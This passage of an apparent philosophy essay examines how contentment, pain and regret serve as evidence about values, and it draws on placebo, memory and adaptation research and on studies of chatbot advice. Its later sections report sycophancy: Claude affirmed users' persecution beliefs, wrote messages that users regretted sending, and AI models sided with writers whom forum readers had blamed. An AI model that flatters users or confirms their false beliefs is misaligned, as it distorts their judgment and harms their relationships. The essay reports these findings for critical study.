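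Larger surveys give Sen's idea mixed support. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) discusses his comparison of Kerala, where people are well educated and live long, with Bihar, which has poor schooling and medical care. Kerala has the highest rate of reported illness in India, and states like Bihar have the lowest. Sen concludes that people in Bihar have more illness than they perceive. Age may account for some of the difference, because people who live longer have more years in which to be ill.

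When researchers compare individuals instead of states, the pattern reverses. Subramanian and colleagues found in 2009 that Indians with no education were about two and a half times as likely to say they had been sick in the previous 15 days as those who had studied beyond secondary school. Srinivasan and colleagues found in data from 2014 that people of lower social and economic status also reported worse health. Hardship does not stop most people from reporting illness. But these studies can't rule out adaptation altogether. If a poor man mentioned two of his five illnesses and a rich man mentioned his only one, the poor man would still report more.

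In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women whose views changed. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She seems to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. After leaving, she helped other battered women go to the police. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently did not think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water and a health visitor, and they would not have chosen to go back.

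Vasanti's value judgment had adapted to her marriage, but she still felt pain. Asking her whether a wife should put up with her husband would have produced a misleading answer, while asking whether he hurt her might have produced a true one. The women in Andhra Pradesh seem to have adapted further, since they did not regard themselves as unwell, but they could presumably still have said what they had eaten that day.

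Asking people about particular events is therefore safer than asking whether they are satisfied. Early Indian health surveys asked whether a person had been confined to bed for a day or unable to carry on as normal. Srinivasan and colleagues note that later rounds counted people as ill if they felt ill, and that the official reports gave no reason for the change. Staff at a care home could likewise ask a resident who she talked to yesterday before asking whether she is lonely.

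### What outsiders get wrong about disability

Treating contentment among disadvantaged people as generally suspect would be dangerous. Disabled people have long complained that others treat their satisfaction as denial. Gerhart and colleagues (1994) found that only 18% of emergency care staff imagined they would be glad to be alive after a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people with such injuries said they were glad. The staff worked with the newly injured and would rarely have seen how those patients were living five years later. Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) found that 82% of 714 American doctors thought people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people.

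The gap between outsiders and insiders doesn't by itself show who is right. Researchers can interview only those who survived and agreed to take part. A defender of the doctors could also say that the survivors have adapted, like the widows of Singur. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled herself, argues against this reply in *The Minority Body* (2016). She argues that physical disability makes a person different but doesn't by itself make her worse off, though prejudice and badly designed surroundings often do. Someone who dismisses disabled people's contentment as adaptive has already assumed that disability is bad for them, when their testimony is supposed to be evidence about whether it is. In the same way, someone who thought it was bad to be gay could explain away every happy gay life.

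Barnes's argument shifts the burden of proof to critics who discount what people say about their own lives. These critics need some evidence of harm besides their conviction that such lives must be bad. Sen offers such evidence when he points to lack of food and early deaths. But Barnes's argument does not prove that disability is neutral. Disabled people disagree among themselves, and a person in constant pain may want a cure that a deaf person would refuse. Someone can also be glad of her life while thinking it would have gone better without her impairment.

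Serene Khader reaches a compatible view from work on poverty. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that a preference deserves suspicion if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we would not expect her to have formed it in better ones. A woman's preference to eat last, after her husband and sons, may meet all three criteria. But Khader denies that such a woman has lost the ability to think for herself. She may be making the best trade available to her, giving up food to keep the goodwill of a family she depends on. An aid worker who suspects an adaptive preference should therefore talk it over with her and keep trusting what she says about everything else.

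Khader's first condition requires some idea of what people need to flourish. She keeps hers vague and looks for agreement across cultures, much as Welchman does with the thin account of welfare drawn from Dewey. Barnes would probably worry that even widely shared ideas of flourishing can reflect prejudice about bodies, because most people who share them are not disabled. An account of flourishing can safely include freedom from hunger but not the ability to walk, since people who use wheelchairs can say how much they miss walking.

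### Tests for doubtful contentment

These arguments suggest some ways to check whether a person's contentment is good evidence. Each way involves changing something about her situation and seeing whether she still holds the same view.

| Does the view survive... | What the care home could do | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New options? | Bring evening visitors back for two months, then let each resident choose | She may keep whatever she is used to, or refuse because she expects the visits to stop again |
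| Free discussion? | Let residents talk among themselves, without staff or the chatbot | One confident speaker may persuade the others |
| Independent information? | Tell residents how people sleep and feel in homes that have visitors | Somebody has to choose the information, and figures say little about what visits are like |

The test of new options seems most valuable when people can try the alternative and then go back. A resident who has recently had both kinds of evening can compare two experiences, whereas one who answers a survey compares her present life with a memory or a guess. The option also has to be readily available, because if a resident must ask a busy carer to arrange each visit, her not asking shows little about whether she wants one.

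Most disabled people cannot take this test, because nobody can offer them a different body for two months. Those who became disabled as adults have lived both ways, but they could not choose between the two lives, and the earlier one may have ended long ago. A contented disabled person's refusal to change is also weaker evidence than it seems. Many non-disabled people would refuse to become disabled, and both refusals may come from attachment to a familiar life.

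Wood learned the most from discussion, because the other women's stories showed her that her trouble was not personal. This worked partly because the scientist was not in the room. Residents who discuss their evenings in front of the manager are unlikely to learn as much. If they have all spent a year talking to the same chatbot, keeping it out of the meeting will not undo the influence it has already had.

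People can learn from information that their condition is not inevitable, as the women in Andhra Pradesh may have done. But the programme there also taught them what to want. When Nussbaum asked what had changed most, they answered together, "We are cleaner now". A sceptic could say that they were repeating what they had been taught, and that the programme had replaced one set of adapted preferences with another. The best reply is that the women had been severely malnourished, whatever anyone had taught them. The case for a similar programme would be much weaker if it had left the women angrier but no better fed or healthier.

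The tests need to apply to complaints and outsiders' pity as well as to contentment. If the home examines only residents who say they are happy, it can detect false contentment but will miss false discontent. The emergency staff might have been less gloomy about spinal injury after a few conversations with people who had one.

Testing can also hurt the people involved. The chapter in which Nussbaum describes these women opens with a passage from a story by Rabindranath Tagore, whose narrator says that neglect causes little pain to women who think little of themselves. The narrator suggests that if a woman cannot change the rules she lives under, learning that they are unjust may only add to her suffering. A home that restores visits for two months to see whether residents miss them afterwards should be ready to continue them.

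### Those who cannot testify

Some of those a value affects, such as animals and infants, have experiences but cannot describe them, so observers have to rely on behaviour and physical signs. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with very little pain relief, partly because many doctors doubted that babies could feel much. In 1987 Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies had heart surgery under the usual light anaesthetic, either with or without the painkiller fentanyl. The babies who did not get fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications after the operation. Although a surge of stress hormones is not a report of pain, doctors who held that babies feel nothing now had to explain why a painkiller made such a difference.

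Animals can sometimes show what they want by choosing. In experiments published in 1977, the biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins let hens choose between a battery cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had lived in cages tended to pick the cage at first but came to prefer the run after some experience of it. Their first choice resembles an adaptive preference, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that they liked cages. Choices have limits as evidence too, because an animal may choose something that later harms it, as people do with sugar.

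The residents with advanced dementia belong partly in this group. They may be unable to say whether they miss their visitors, but a carer can see whether they eat, are restless in the evening, or brighten when somebody sits beside them. The carer is interpreting what she sees, so it would help to have a second observer who doesn't know which residents had a visit that day.

We cannot observe how future people behave. Kitcher wants present-day conversations to represent them, which he says takes moral imagination, and he regards the Citizens' Convention on Climate that President Macron set up in France as a good start. But those who speak for future people can draw only on forecasts and on how people fare today in similar conditions. We can forecast a good deal about heat and hunger, but much less about what people will care about in a hundred years, and a representative will probably fill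 that gap with the values of her own time. If those are the values being tested, what she says on behalf of future people adds no evidence for them.

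## How far can belief, memory and habit reshape suffering and contentment?

People who speak for future generations have to guess what those generations will care about, but they can be fairly sure that toothache will still be bad. Pain seems to be among the things influence can change least. If so, when a value causes pain, the pain is an objection to it that conversation can't remove. Some philosophers go further and claim that pleasure and pain are the only things whose value we can know.

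### Can people tell by introspection that pain is bad?

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, argues for the stronger claim from three premises:

1. The reliability of a way of forming beliefs is the probability that the beliefs it produces are true.
2. Introspection, in the sense of attending to what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
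3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable unless it starts from moral beliefs that are already true.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing, and he thinks the same reasoning shows that displeasure is bad.

He defends the third premise by pointing to how much people have disagreed about slavery, sex and even genocide. If moral facts are objective, at least one side in each dispute is wrong, so whatever produces most moral beliefs must also produce many false ones. He supports the second premise by noting that introspection is reliable about other features of experience, such as how loud a sound seems. He thinks we can extend that trust to the goodness of pleasure, just as Galileo could believe what his telescope showed of Jupiter's moons because it had shown distant things on earth accurately.

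This result would be useful for testing values that people and AI shape together. Disagreement would undermine the belief that independence matters more than company, as it does many other beliefs. But a resident's misery at three in the morning would be bad whatever she and the chatbot had come to believe.

The comparison with loudness is the weakest part of the argument. Loudness is part of what hearing a sound is like, but a sceptic can agree that pleasure feels good and still ask whether it is good. In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu answers that pleasant feelings such as hope accurately represent whatever shares their pleasant character, which includes pleasure itself. He leaves defending that theory for another time, and the theory is far more controversial than the claim that people know when they are in pain.

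In the 2022 essay *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith disputes the idea that we have special access to the value of pleasure. If that value is something beyond the natural world, he argues, we still need to explain how we could detect it, and talk of "direct acquaintance" doesn't help. Sinhababu tries to avoid this problem by identifying goodness with pleasure, as chemists identify water with H2O. But he admits that when two things are identical in this way, someone can know that one is present without knowing that the other is.

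Another difficulty is that some patients say they feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* mentions numerous published cases. Many philosophers conclude that pain is bad only because people dislike it, which would matter here because influence can change what people dislike. Guy Kahane replies in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience* that this doesn't follow, because even if pain is harmless to someone who doesn't dislike it, its badness for everyone else could still be objective and come from how it feels. In *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2010), he also argues that a person who feels pain for the first time learns something new about what she has reason to do. Kahane therefore thinks experience can teach people about value, but the cases he discusses suggest that a carer should ask a resident whether her pain bothers her as well as whether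 it hurts.

Sinhababu argues that if introspection shows pain to be bad, then another person's pain must be bad too if it feels the same. Dewey could not say this to the landlord who cared nothing for his tenants. The landlord would have to admit that their misery is bad, though he could still ask why he should pay to end it. Sinhababu's account does not connect moral concepts with reasons or motivation. He holds that an action is better in one respect if it leads to a better state of affairs, but he allows that it makes sense to think an obligation could outweigh this. Painful physiotherapy may also be worth having. Felt badness therefore counts against whatever causes it, but people need other premises to decide what to do.

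Introspection also covers only the pain someone feels now. She can't use it to find out what caused the pain, how much worse it is because she expected it, or how much of it she had last month.

### How much expectation changes pain

A placebo effect is an improvement caused by a person's beliefs about a treatment or past experience of it, not by anything active in the treatment. A nocebo effect is a worsening with the same kind of cause.

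Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects in healthy individuals*, measured both effects in 104 volunteers. They attached an electrode to each person's arm and falsely said it would change the arm's sensitivity to pain. During training, they applied heat, secretly lowering it after one signal on the screen and raising it after another. In the test that followed, the heat was the same after every signal, set to cause pain of about 60 on a scale of 100. People rated the pain 4 points lower after the signal for relief and 11 points higher after the signal for more pain. A week later, the differences were still about 5 and 9 points.

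Conscious expectation seems to explain only part of the change in pain. Just before the first test, participants expected more relief than worsening, yet the worsening was larger. How much change they expected did not significantly predict how much they felt. In *Association of nocebo hyperalgesia and basic somatosensory characteristics in a large cohort*, researchers told about 600 people what to expect without training them. Suggestion alone reduced pain by 1.1% and increased it by 7.2%. With training, the figures were 3.3% and 11.9%.

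Pooled estimates are somewhat higher for relief. According to *Placebo effects on cutaneous pain and itch*, suggestion alone relieves experimental pain by 0.38 standard deviations. Suggestion with training relieves it by 0.59, or 0.41 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished. On this scale, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a moderate one.

Biologists have traced part of the relief from deceptive placebos to opioids that the body makes itself, so some people do hurt less. Participants may also be telling researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Expectation moved a pain rating of 60 by only a few points, so the heat still hurt, and these were brief pains that healthy people had agreed to and could stop.

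Patients in the placebo groups of clinical trials often improve much more than this. *A meta-analysis of pain intensity changes after placebo interventions in facial pain* (2026) puts the average reduction at about 30%. But many of those patients would have improved anyway, because people tend to enter trials when their symptoms are at their worst. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* covers 37 trials that included an untreated group. Patients improved by 0.24 standard deviations with no treatment, 0.44 with a placebo and 1.01 with the active treatment, so more than half of the improvement in the placebo groups would have happened without the placebo. Similarly, residents who seem happier six months after a change in their care may just have recovered from a bad winter.

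### Relief without better breathing

Asthma is useful for comparing what patients feel with what happens in their bodies, because a machine can measure how much air they breathe out. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a trial in which 46 patients stopped their medication and then received each of four treatments in turn.

| Treatment | Relief that patients reported | Improvement in lung function |
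|---|---|---|
| Inhaler with the drug albuterol | 50% | 20.1% |
| Placebo inhaler | 45% | about 7.5% |
| Sham acupuncture | 46% | about 7.5% |
| None | 21% | about 7.5% |

Patients felt nearly as much relief from the placebo inhaler as from the drug, although the placebo did no more for their lungs than no treatment. The relief was worth having for its own sake, but a patient who trusted it during a severe attack could be in danger.

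Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, found a similar gap across 60 trials with 4,648 participants, all of whom knew when they were getting a placebo. Placebos improved self-reported outcomes by 0.39 standard deviations, but objective outcomes, such as physiological measurements and behaviour, by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Since nobody was blind to the treatment, some people may have reported improvement out of politeness. The result for objective outcomes is also imprecise, because it comes from 17 comparisons and is compatible with an effect of up to 0.29.

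Other reviews suggest that belief can change objective outcomes that depend on effort. *Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Motor Performance* (2025) reports average placebo effect sizes from 0.09 to 0.93 across earlier reviews of strength, endurance and similar abilities. A runner who believes that a pill will help may try harder and actually run faster. So the residents' hopes for the care home's new arrangement might affect how far they can walk more than they affect their weight.

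### Remembered pain

Most judgments about a way of life rely on memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues tested whether people remember pain well enough to avoid more of it. In a short trial, thirty-two male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C. Most found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first.

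The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, including 17 of the 21 whose discomfort had clearly dropped at the end. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 people made the same choice. Most of the original students said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the pain of the short one plus more. Most also knew which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use that knowledge.

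Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down for the extra half-minute. Nothing the students said suggested that they had chosen a little more pain for the sake of a better memory, though one could argue that such a choice is worthwhile because people have to live with their memories.

Doctors have tried to use this effect. In a trial with 682 patients, *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003), doctors ended half of the examinations by leaving the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes. These examinations lasted about a minute longer but were less painful at the end. Afterwards, these patients rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the other group. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared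 with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for medical histories and findings. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak-End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports the higher return rate without mentioning the adjustment. Armitage argues that doctors who prolong an examination to use this effect without telling the patient fail to respect the patient's autonomy.

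The patients' milder ratings are a small example of manufactured evidence, which is a report or feeling of approval that influence produces without improving the person's life. These patients endured at least as much as the others but rated the examination more favorably. A chatbot that ended each conversation with a warm goodnight might likewise improve how residents remembered their evenings.

However, people's memories usually do reflect how an experience felt overall. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found that the worst or best moment of an experience and its final moment together predict people's later judgments well, with a correlation of 0.58. The average of all the moments predicted those judgments about equally well, while the length of the experience made almost no difference. *End-of-visit experience and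 patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of peaks and endings weakens between three and seven weeks later. It also cites surveys in which people judged whole days mainly by how they had felt on average and largely ignored how the day ended. Back (2025) found that the effect depends on how researchers word the question. The warm goodnight might therefore influence what a resident says about one conversation but have little effect on what she says about her month.

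### Getting used to misfortune

A person can also feel better after a misfortune because she has got used to it. In 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman asked 29 people whom accidents had paralysed how happy they were. Their answers averaged about 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 4.0 for 22 lottery winners and 3.8 for 22 people who had experienced neither. The paralysed group was clearly less happy than the others, and nobody had measured their happiness beforehand, so the study doesn't prove that people adapt to almost anything, though many writers have cited it as proof.

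Surveys that question the same people every year can make that comparison. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas reported on 679 Germans, followed for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell and then recovered little, and a smaller British sample showed the same pattern. As Barnes would point out, the drop doesn't show that impairment itself made them worse off. The economist Andrew Clark and colleagues found in 2008 that Germans who lost a husband or wife eventually returned to their earlier level of satisfaction, while men who stayed unemployed did not. In a later study of almost 54,000 people in Germany, Clark and two co-authors found no adaptation to poverty.

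Whether people appear to have adapted to an event also depends on what researchers ask them. Maike Luhmann and colleagues combined 188 publications in 2012 and found that most events affected people's judgments of their lives more strongly and consistently than their day-to-day feelings. A resident might therefore feel cheerful most evenings and still think her life has got worse.

Lasting unhappiness is stronger evidence against an arrangement than early unhappiness, because people have had time to get used to the arrangement and are still unhappy. Contentment that returns is harder to interpret, since someone may have found new friends and things to do, or may just have formed an adaptive preference, meaning they have come to want only what is available to them.

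### Nozick's experience machine

A person can be truly and lastingly content, and report it accurately, but still lack something that matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give someone any experience she wanted. While floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, she would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know that it wasn't happening. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and we want to be a certain kind of person.

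If he is right, a person can feel as good as possible without living well. Sinhababu admits that such examples make his view counterintuitive, but replies that the intuitions come from the same unreliable processes as other moral beliefs. Some of the reluctance may also come from attachment to the life one already has. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave for a real life very different from the one they knew. Nearly half preferred to stay. That weakens the claim that everyone wants a real life no matter what they must give up, although roughly half of the students did choose to give up everything familiar for it.

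Contentment can be poor evidence of whether someone has what she values, whether or not pleasure is the only good. Suppose a resident believes that a volunteer writes to her each evening, but the messages come from a chatbot. Her evenings feel just as they would if the volunteer existed. If she would be upset to learn the truth, then something is missing by her own standards. Asking how her evenings feel won't reveal this, so someone has to check who is writing to her.

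### When living by a value changes the judge

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the American philosopher L. A. Paul, raises a problem for Dewey's method, because the person who judges how a choice turned out may differ from the person who made it. Paul is interested in experiences that teach someone what a kind of life is like, which they could not have known beforehand, and also change what they care about. Her main real example is becoming a parent. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire, which all your vampire friends recommend, though they say you can't understand it until you have done it.

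A woman who cares most about her work may have a child, come to care most about the child, and be glad of her choice. Her gladness is sincere, but she is judging by preferences that the choice gave her. If she had stayed childless, she might have been equally glad by the preferences she would have kept. Paul doesn't think that either set of preferences is obviously the right one to decide by, and suggests that people choose partly on whether they want to discover who they would become.

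Some critics reply that people can look at how similar people have fared. That is often sensible, and the woman could learn a good deal this way about how parenthood would affect her sleep and money. It helps less with the change in preferences, because the parents who report being satisfied have already gone through that change. Their satisfaction does not settle whether someone who has not changed should become a parent.

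Living by a value for years can have the same double effect. A resident who learns to value independence may discover new pleasures in solitude, as Kahane's imaginary person discovers something on first feeling pain. She may also just stop caring about company. In both cases she will say that independence suits her. A trial return to her old life might help distinguish the two, since a pleasure she discovered should still appeal to her then. Another check is to look for consequences that she would have counted for or against the arrangement both before and after the change. John Stuart Mill's breakdown is impressive partly because misery was unwelcome both to the young follower of Bentham and to the man he became.

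### Which kind of evidence gives way most easily

Of the three kinds of evidence, contentment is probably the easiest for expectation alone to change, followed by suffering and then practical failure.

The strongest evidence is for putting practical failure last, as long as it means something others can measure that doesn't depend on effort. The placebo inhaler made patients feel better without improving their lung function, and the open-label placebos had no clear effect on objective outcomes. But lung function is only a rough stand-in for the failures a bad value might cause, such as falls or missed meals, and hardly any of these trials measured such failures.

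Suffering is easier to reshape, but not equally in both directions. In the heat experiments, expectation increased pain more easily than it reduced it. It is therefore somewhat unlikely that a reassuring chatbot could talk people out of severe pain, and more likely that frightening talk about chatbots could make some people feel worse. But nearly all of this evidence concerns brief physical pain, and expectation may affect loneliness or grief quite differently.

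The claim that contentment is easier to change than suffering rests mostly on inference. To say that she is content, a person has to remember a stretch of her life, decide what to compare it with and sum it up, and expectation can affect each step. Recognizing that a burn hurts takes much less interpretation. But no trial discussed here compares the two directly. *Open-label placebos* (Spille, Fendel and colleagues, 2023) found an average effect of 0.43 on healthy people's self-reports, but that figure combines well-being with pain, stress, sadness and itching.

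The trials are also short. Half of the ones Fendel and colleagues reviewed lasted a week or less, and the average participant was about 30. For illnesses that last for years, *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (2026) found that researchers had reported effect sizes too inconsistently to compare. None of these experiments resembles a year of nightly conversation with an eighty-five-year-old who has few other people to talk to.

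## Do people notice when acting on a chatbot's advice goes badly?

It would be hard to run an experiment on a year of nightly conversation, but millions of people already ask chatbots what to do, and many act on the answers. Like the value judgments that Dewey described, advice contains a prediction about how things will turn out. Suppose the chatbot advises the care home's manager to send a firm letter to the daughter who complained. If he rates the advice before he posts the letter, his rating can reflect only how good it sounded. By the end of the week, his opinion could provide evidence from outside the conversation, but only if he notices how she took the letter and connects her reaction with the advice.

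### Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it could distort users' judgment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about the world are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

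Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe the forest is only scrubland. Talking to it might draw her into putting economic needs first, although she cares more about the forest. Or she might be short of time and let it write her public comment, which then misstates her position.

A transcript seldom shows what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to distortion. They compare this with the power of a doctor, whose expertise and control over prescriptions create a potential to harm patients even if the doctor never misuses them. Similarly, a user who asks whether she is a good person and accepts the answer gives the chatbot an opening to replace her values with others, whether or not that happens.

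The conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as most requests for help with code, and a stronger one graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for distortion. When the researchers compared its grades with human ones, over 95% fell within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". For conversations with at least moderate potential, the stronger model also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user saying she regretted following the advice.

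| What could become distorted | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

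Users usually asked for these verdicts, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and they rarely disputed the answer. Sharma and colleagues think people reasonably defer to others in many situations, but they consider deference a problem if it leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that do not fit her values.

### Why the ratings fell

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, whether the distortion was of beliefs, value judgments or actions.

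The pattern changed when there were signs that distortion had happened. The share of positive ratings was well below average when users seemed to have acted on distorted value judgments or done things that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had written. It stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. This might mean that experience corrects people's approval of bad advice about values and actions, but not of false information.

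The rated conversations include some distorted value judgments, although the researchers had found none in a different sample of 1.5 million conversations. They drew that larger sample at random from a single week. The rated conversations cover more than a year, and people are more likely to rate a conversation that struck them as very good or very bad, so unusual cases had a better chance of turning up. Such cases were probably still rare, which makes the result for value judgments less secure than the one for actions.

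A bigger problem with reading the low ratings as proof that people notice is that the researchers identified distorted value judgments and actions largely by users' expressions of regret. Someone who has just written that she regrets taking Claude's advice is likely to give it a thumbs down, which is how Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings. A false belief could count as adopted without any regret, so the difference between the two results may partly reflect how the cases were identified.

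Researchers also can't tell from the ratings how many people notice. Suppose 1,000 people damage a friendship by sending a message that a chatbot wrote. If 800 of them realise this and one in ten of those returns to the conversation to say so, researchers will find 80 cases. If only 80 realise it and the same share returns, they will find eight. Neither count will include the people who never noticed. If nine in ten of those who return give a thumbs down, about 10% of the ratings will be positive either way.

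Still, the conversations show that some people notice without being asked. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, often to someone they were dating, a former partner or a relative. Many regretted it at once, saying the message didn't sound like them or they should have trusted their own intuition. Some recipients had rejected or blocked the user.

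In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe in conspiracies, hidden surveillance or a love interest's secret feelings. Some of them lost money, relationships or their health by acting on these beliefs, and most went on believing. They could use the beliefs themselves to explain the losses away. In some of the most serious conversations about persecution, users treated technical glitches and colleagues' ordinary behaviour as proof of a plot, and Claude agreed with them. Someone who thinks her family is part of the plot can take their alarm as further proof. Experience is then no longer a useful check, because no outcome can count against the belief. These details come from summaries written by a language model, and the researchers found during development that such summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

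### Changed values may leave nothing to regret

Sharma and colleagues found no distorted value judgments in the December sample, but they warn that they may have missed some. Their method could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. People may feel regret without telling the chatbot, or realise only years later that they had lost touch with what they cared about.

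Co-evolved values make this harder still, because people regret an outcome only if they keep some of the values by which it looks bad. Suppose the woman who asked a chatbot all winter about her difficult brother stops visiting him. If she still believes she owes him her company, she may soon feel that she has done wrong. But if the conversations have convinced her that she owes him nothing, she has no reason for regret. The more completely the chatbot has changed her values, the less likely this method is to detect a problem.

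A record of what she valued in the autumn would show that her values had changed, but not whether the change was for the better, since she may have freed herself from a brother who treated her badly. A result she would have minded both before and after the winter, such as having nobody to call when she is ill, would be more useful evidence.

### High scores for being told what to do

If developers train a chatbot to win immediate approval, they may reward it for taking over people's decisions. To see whether this was likely, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations, each ending with a request that invited a disempowering answer. Claude produced 32 answers to each, and a model of the kind developers use in training scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did little to change the share that were disempowering.

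One example shows why the scores are hard to interpret. A user has a report due at five, has not eaten by early afternoon, and asks the chatbot to decide what to do. One answer orders the user to stop and eat. The other also suggests eating, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds manageable. The scoring model rated the first answer higher. A hungry person with a deadline might reasonably prefer it too, and would be no worse off for following it, so a high rating for a directive answer is weak evidence of harm. A rating given at five, once the user knew how the advice had turned out, would be more informative.

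### A trial of following advice

The Claude study could not compare people who took advice with similar people who did not. A randomised trial can come closer to that comparison. In one, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK each talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

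The trial had nine conditions. In eight of them, participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three choices: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps or general advice, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked about their hobbies and interests.

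Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People did not seem more careful when more was at stake. They were about as likely to follow advice that was time-consuming, consequential or hard to reverse as advice that was not. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

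The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. At the follow-up, participants whose chatbot had personal information did slightly better than those whose chatbot had none, but no better than the control group.

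People who followed the chatbot's advice thought it had helped, rating how much better it had made them feel about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not followed it. But the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies, and someone who felt better after taking the chatbot's career advice could not have known that. People who are ready to make changes may also be more likely to follow advice and to feel better.

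People can also wrongly blame a chatbot's advice when they get worse. They can tell from their own experience how they are doing, but they often need a comparison group to find out why. Between the first session and the follow-up, roughly 6% to 8% of the people in each condition became clearly more depressed or anxious, and the rates were similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. A participant who got worse after following advice about her marriage might well have blamed the advice. She might have been right, but these figures give her no particular reason to think so.

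This trial cannot show whether people notice bad advice, because participants got very little of it. The researchers used an automatic filter to block any answer that looked harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful answer. Participants also reported for themselves whether they followed the advice, and some may have said they did because they thought the researchers expected it. People have no reason to stop approving of advice that is mostly sensible and changes little in the long run.

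### When the chatbot takes the user's side

Advice about a quarrel can go wrong more easily, since the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

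The team then ran three experiments. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and the chatbot did one or the other. The table gives the effect of endorsement compared with criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
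|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

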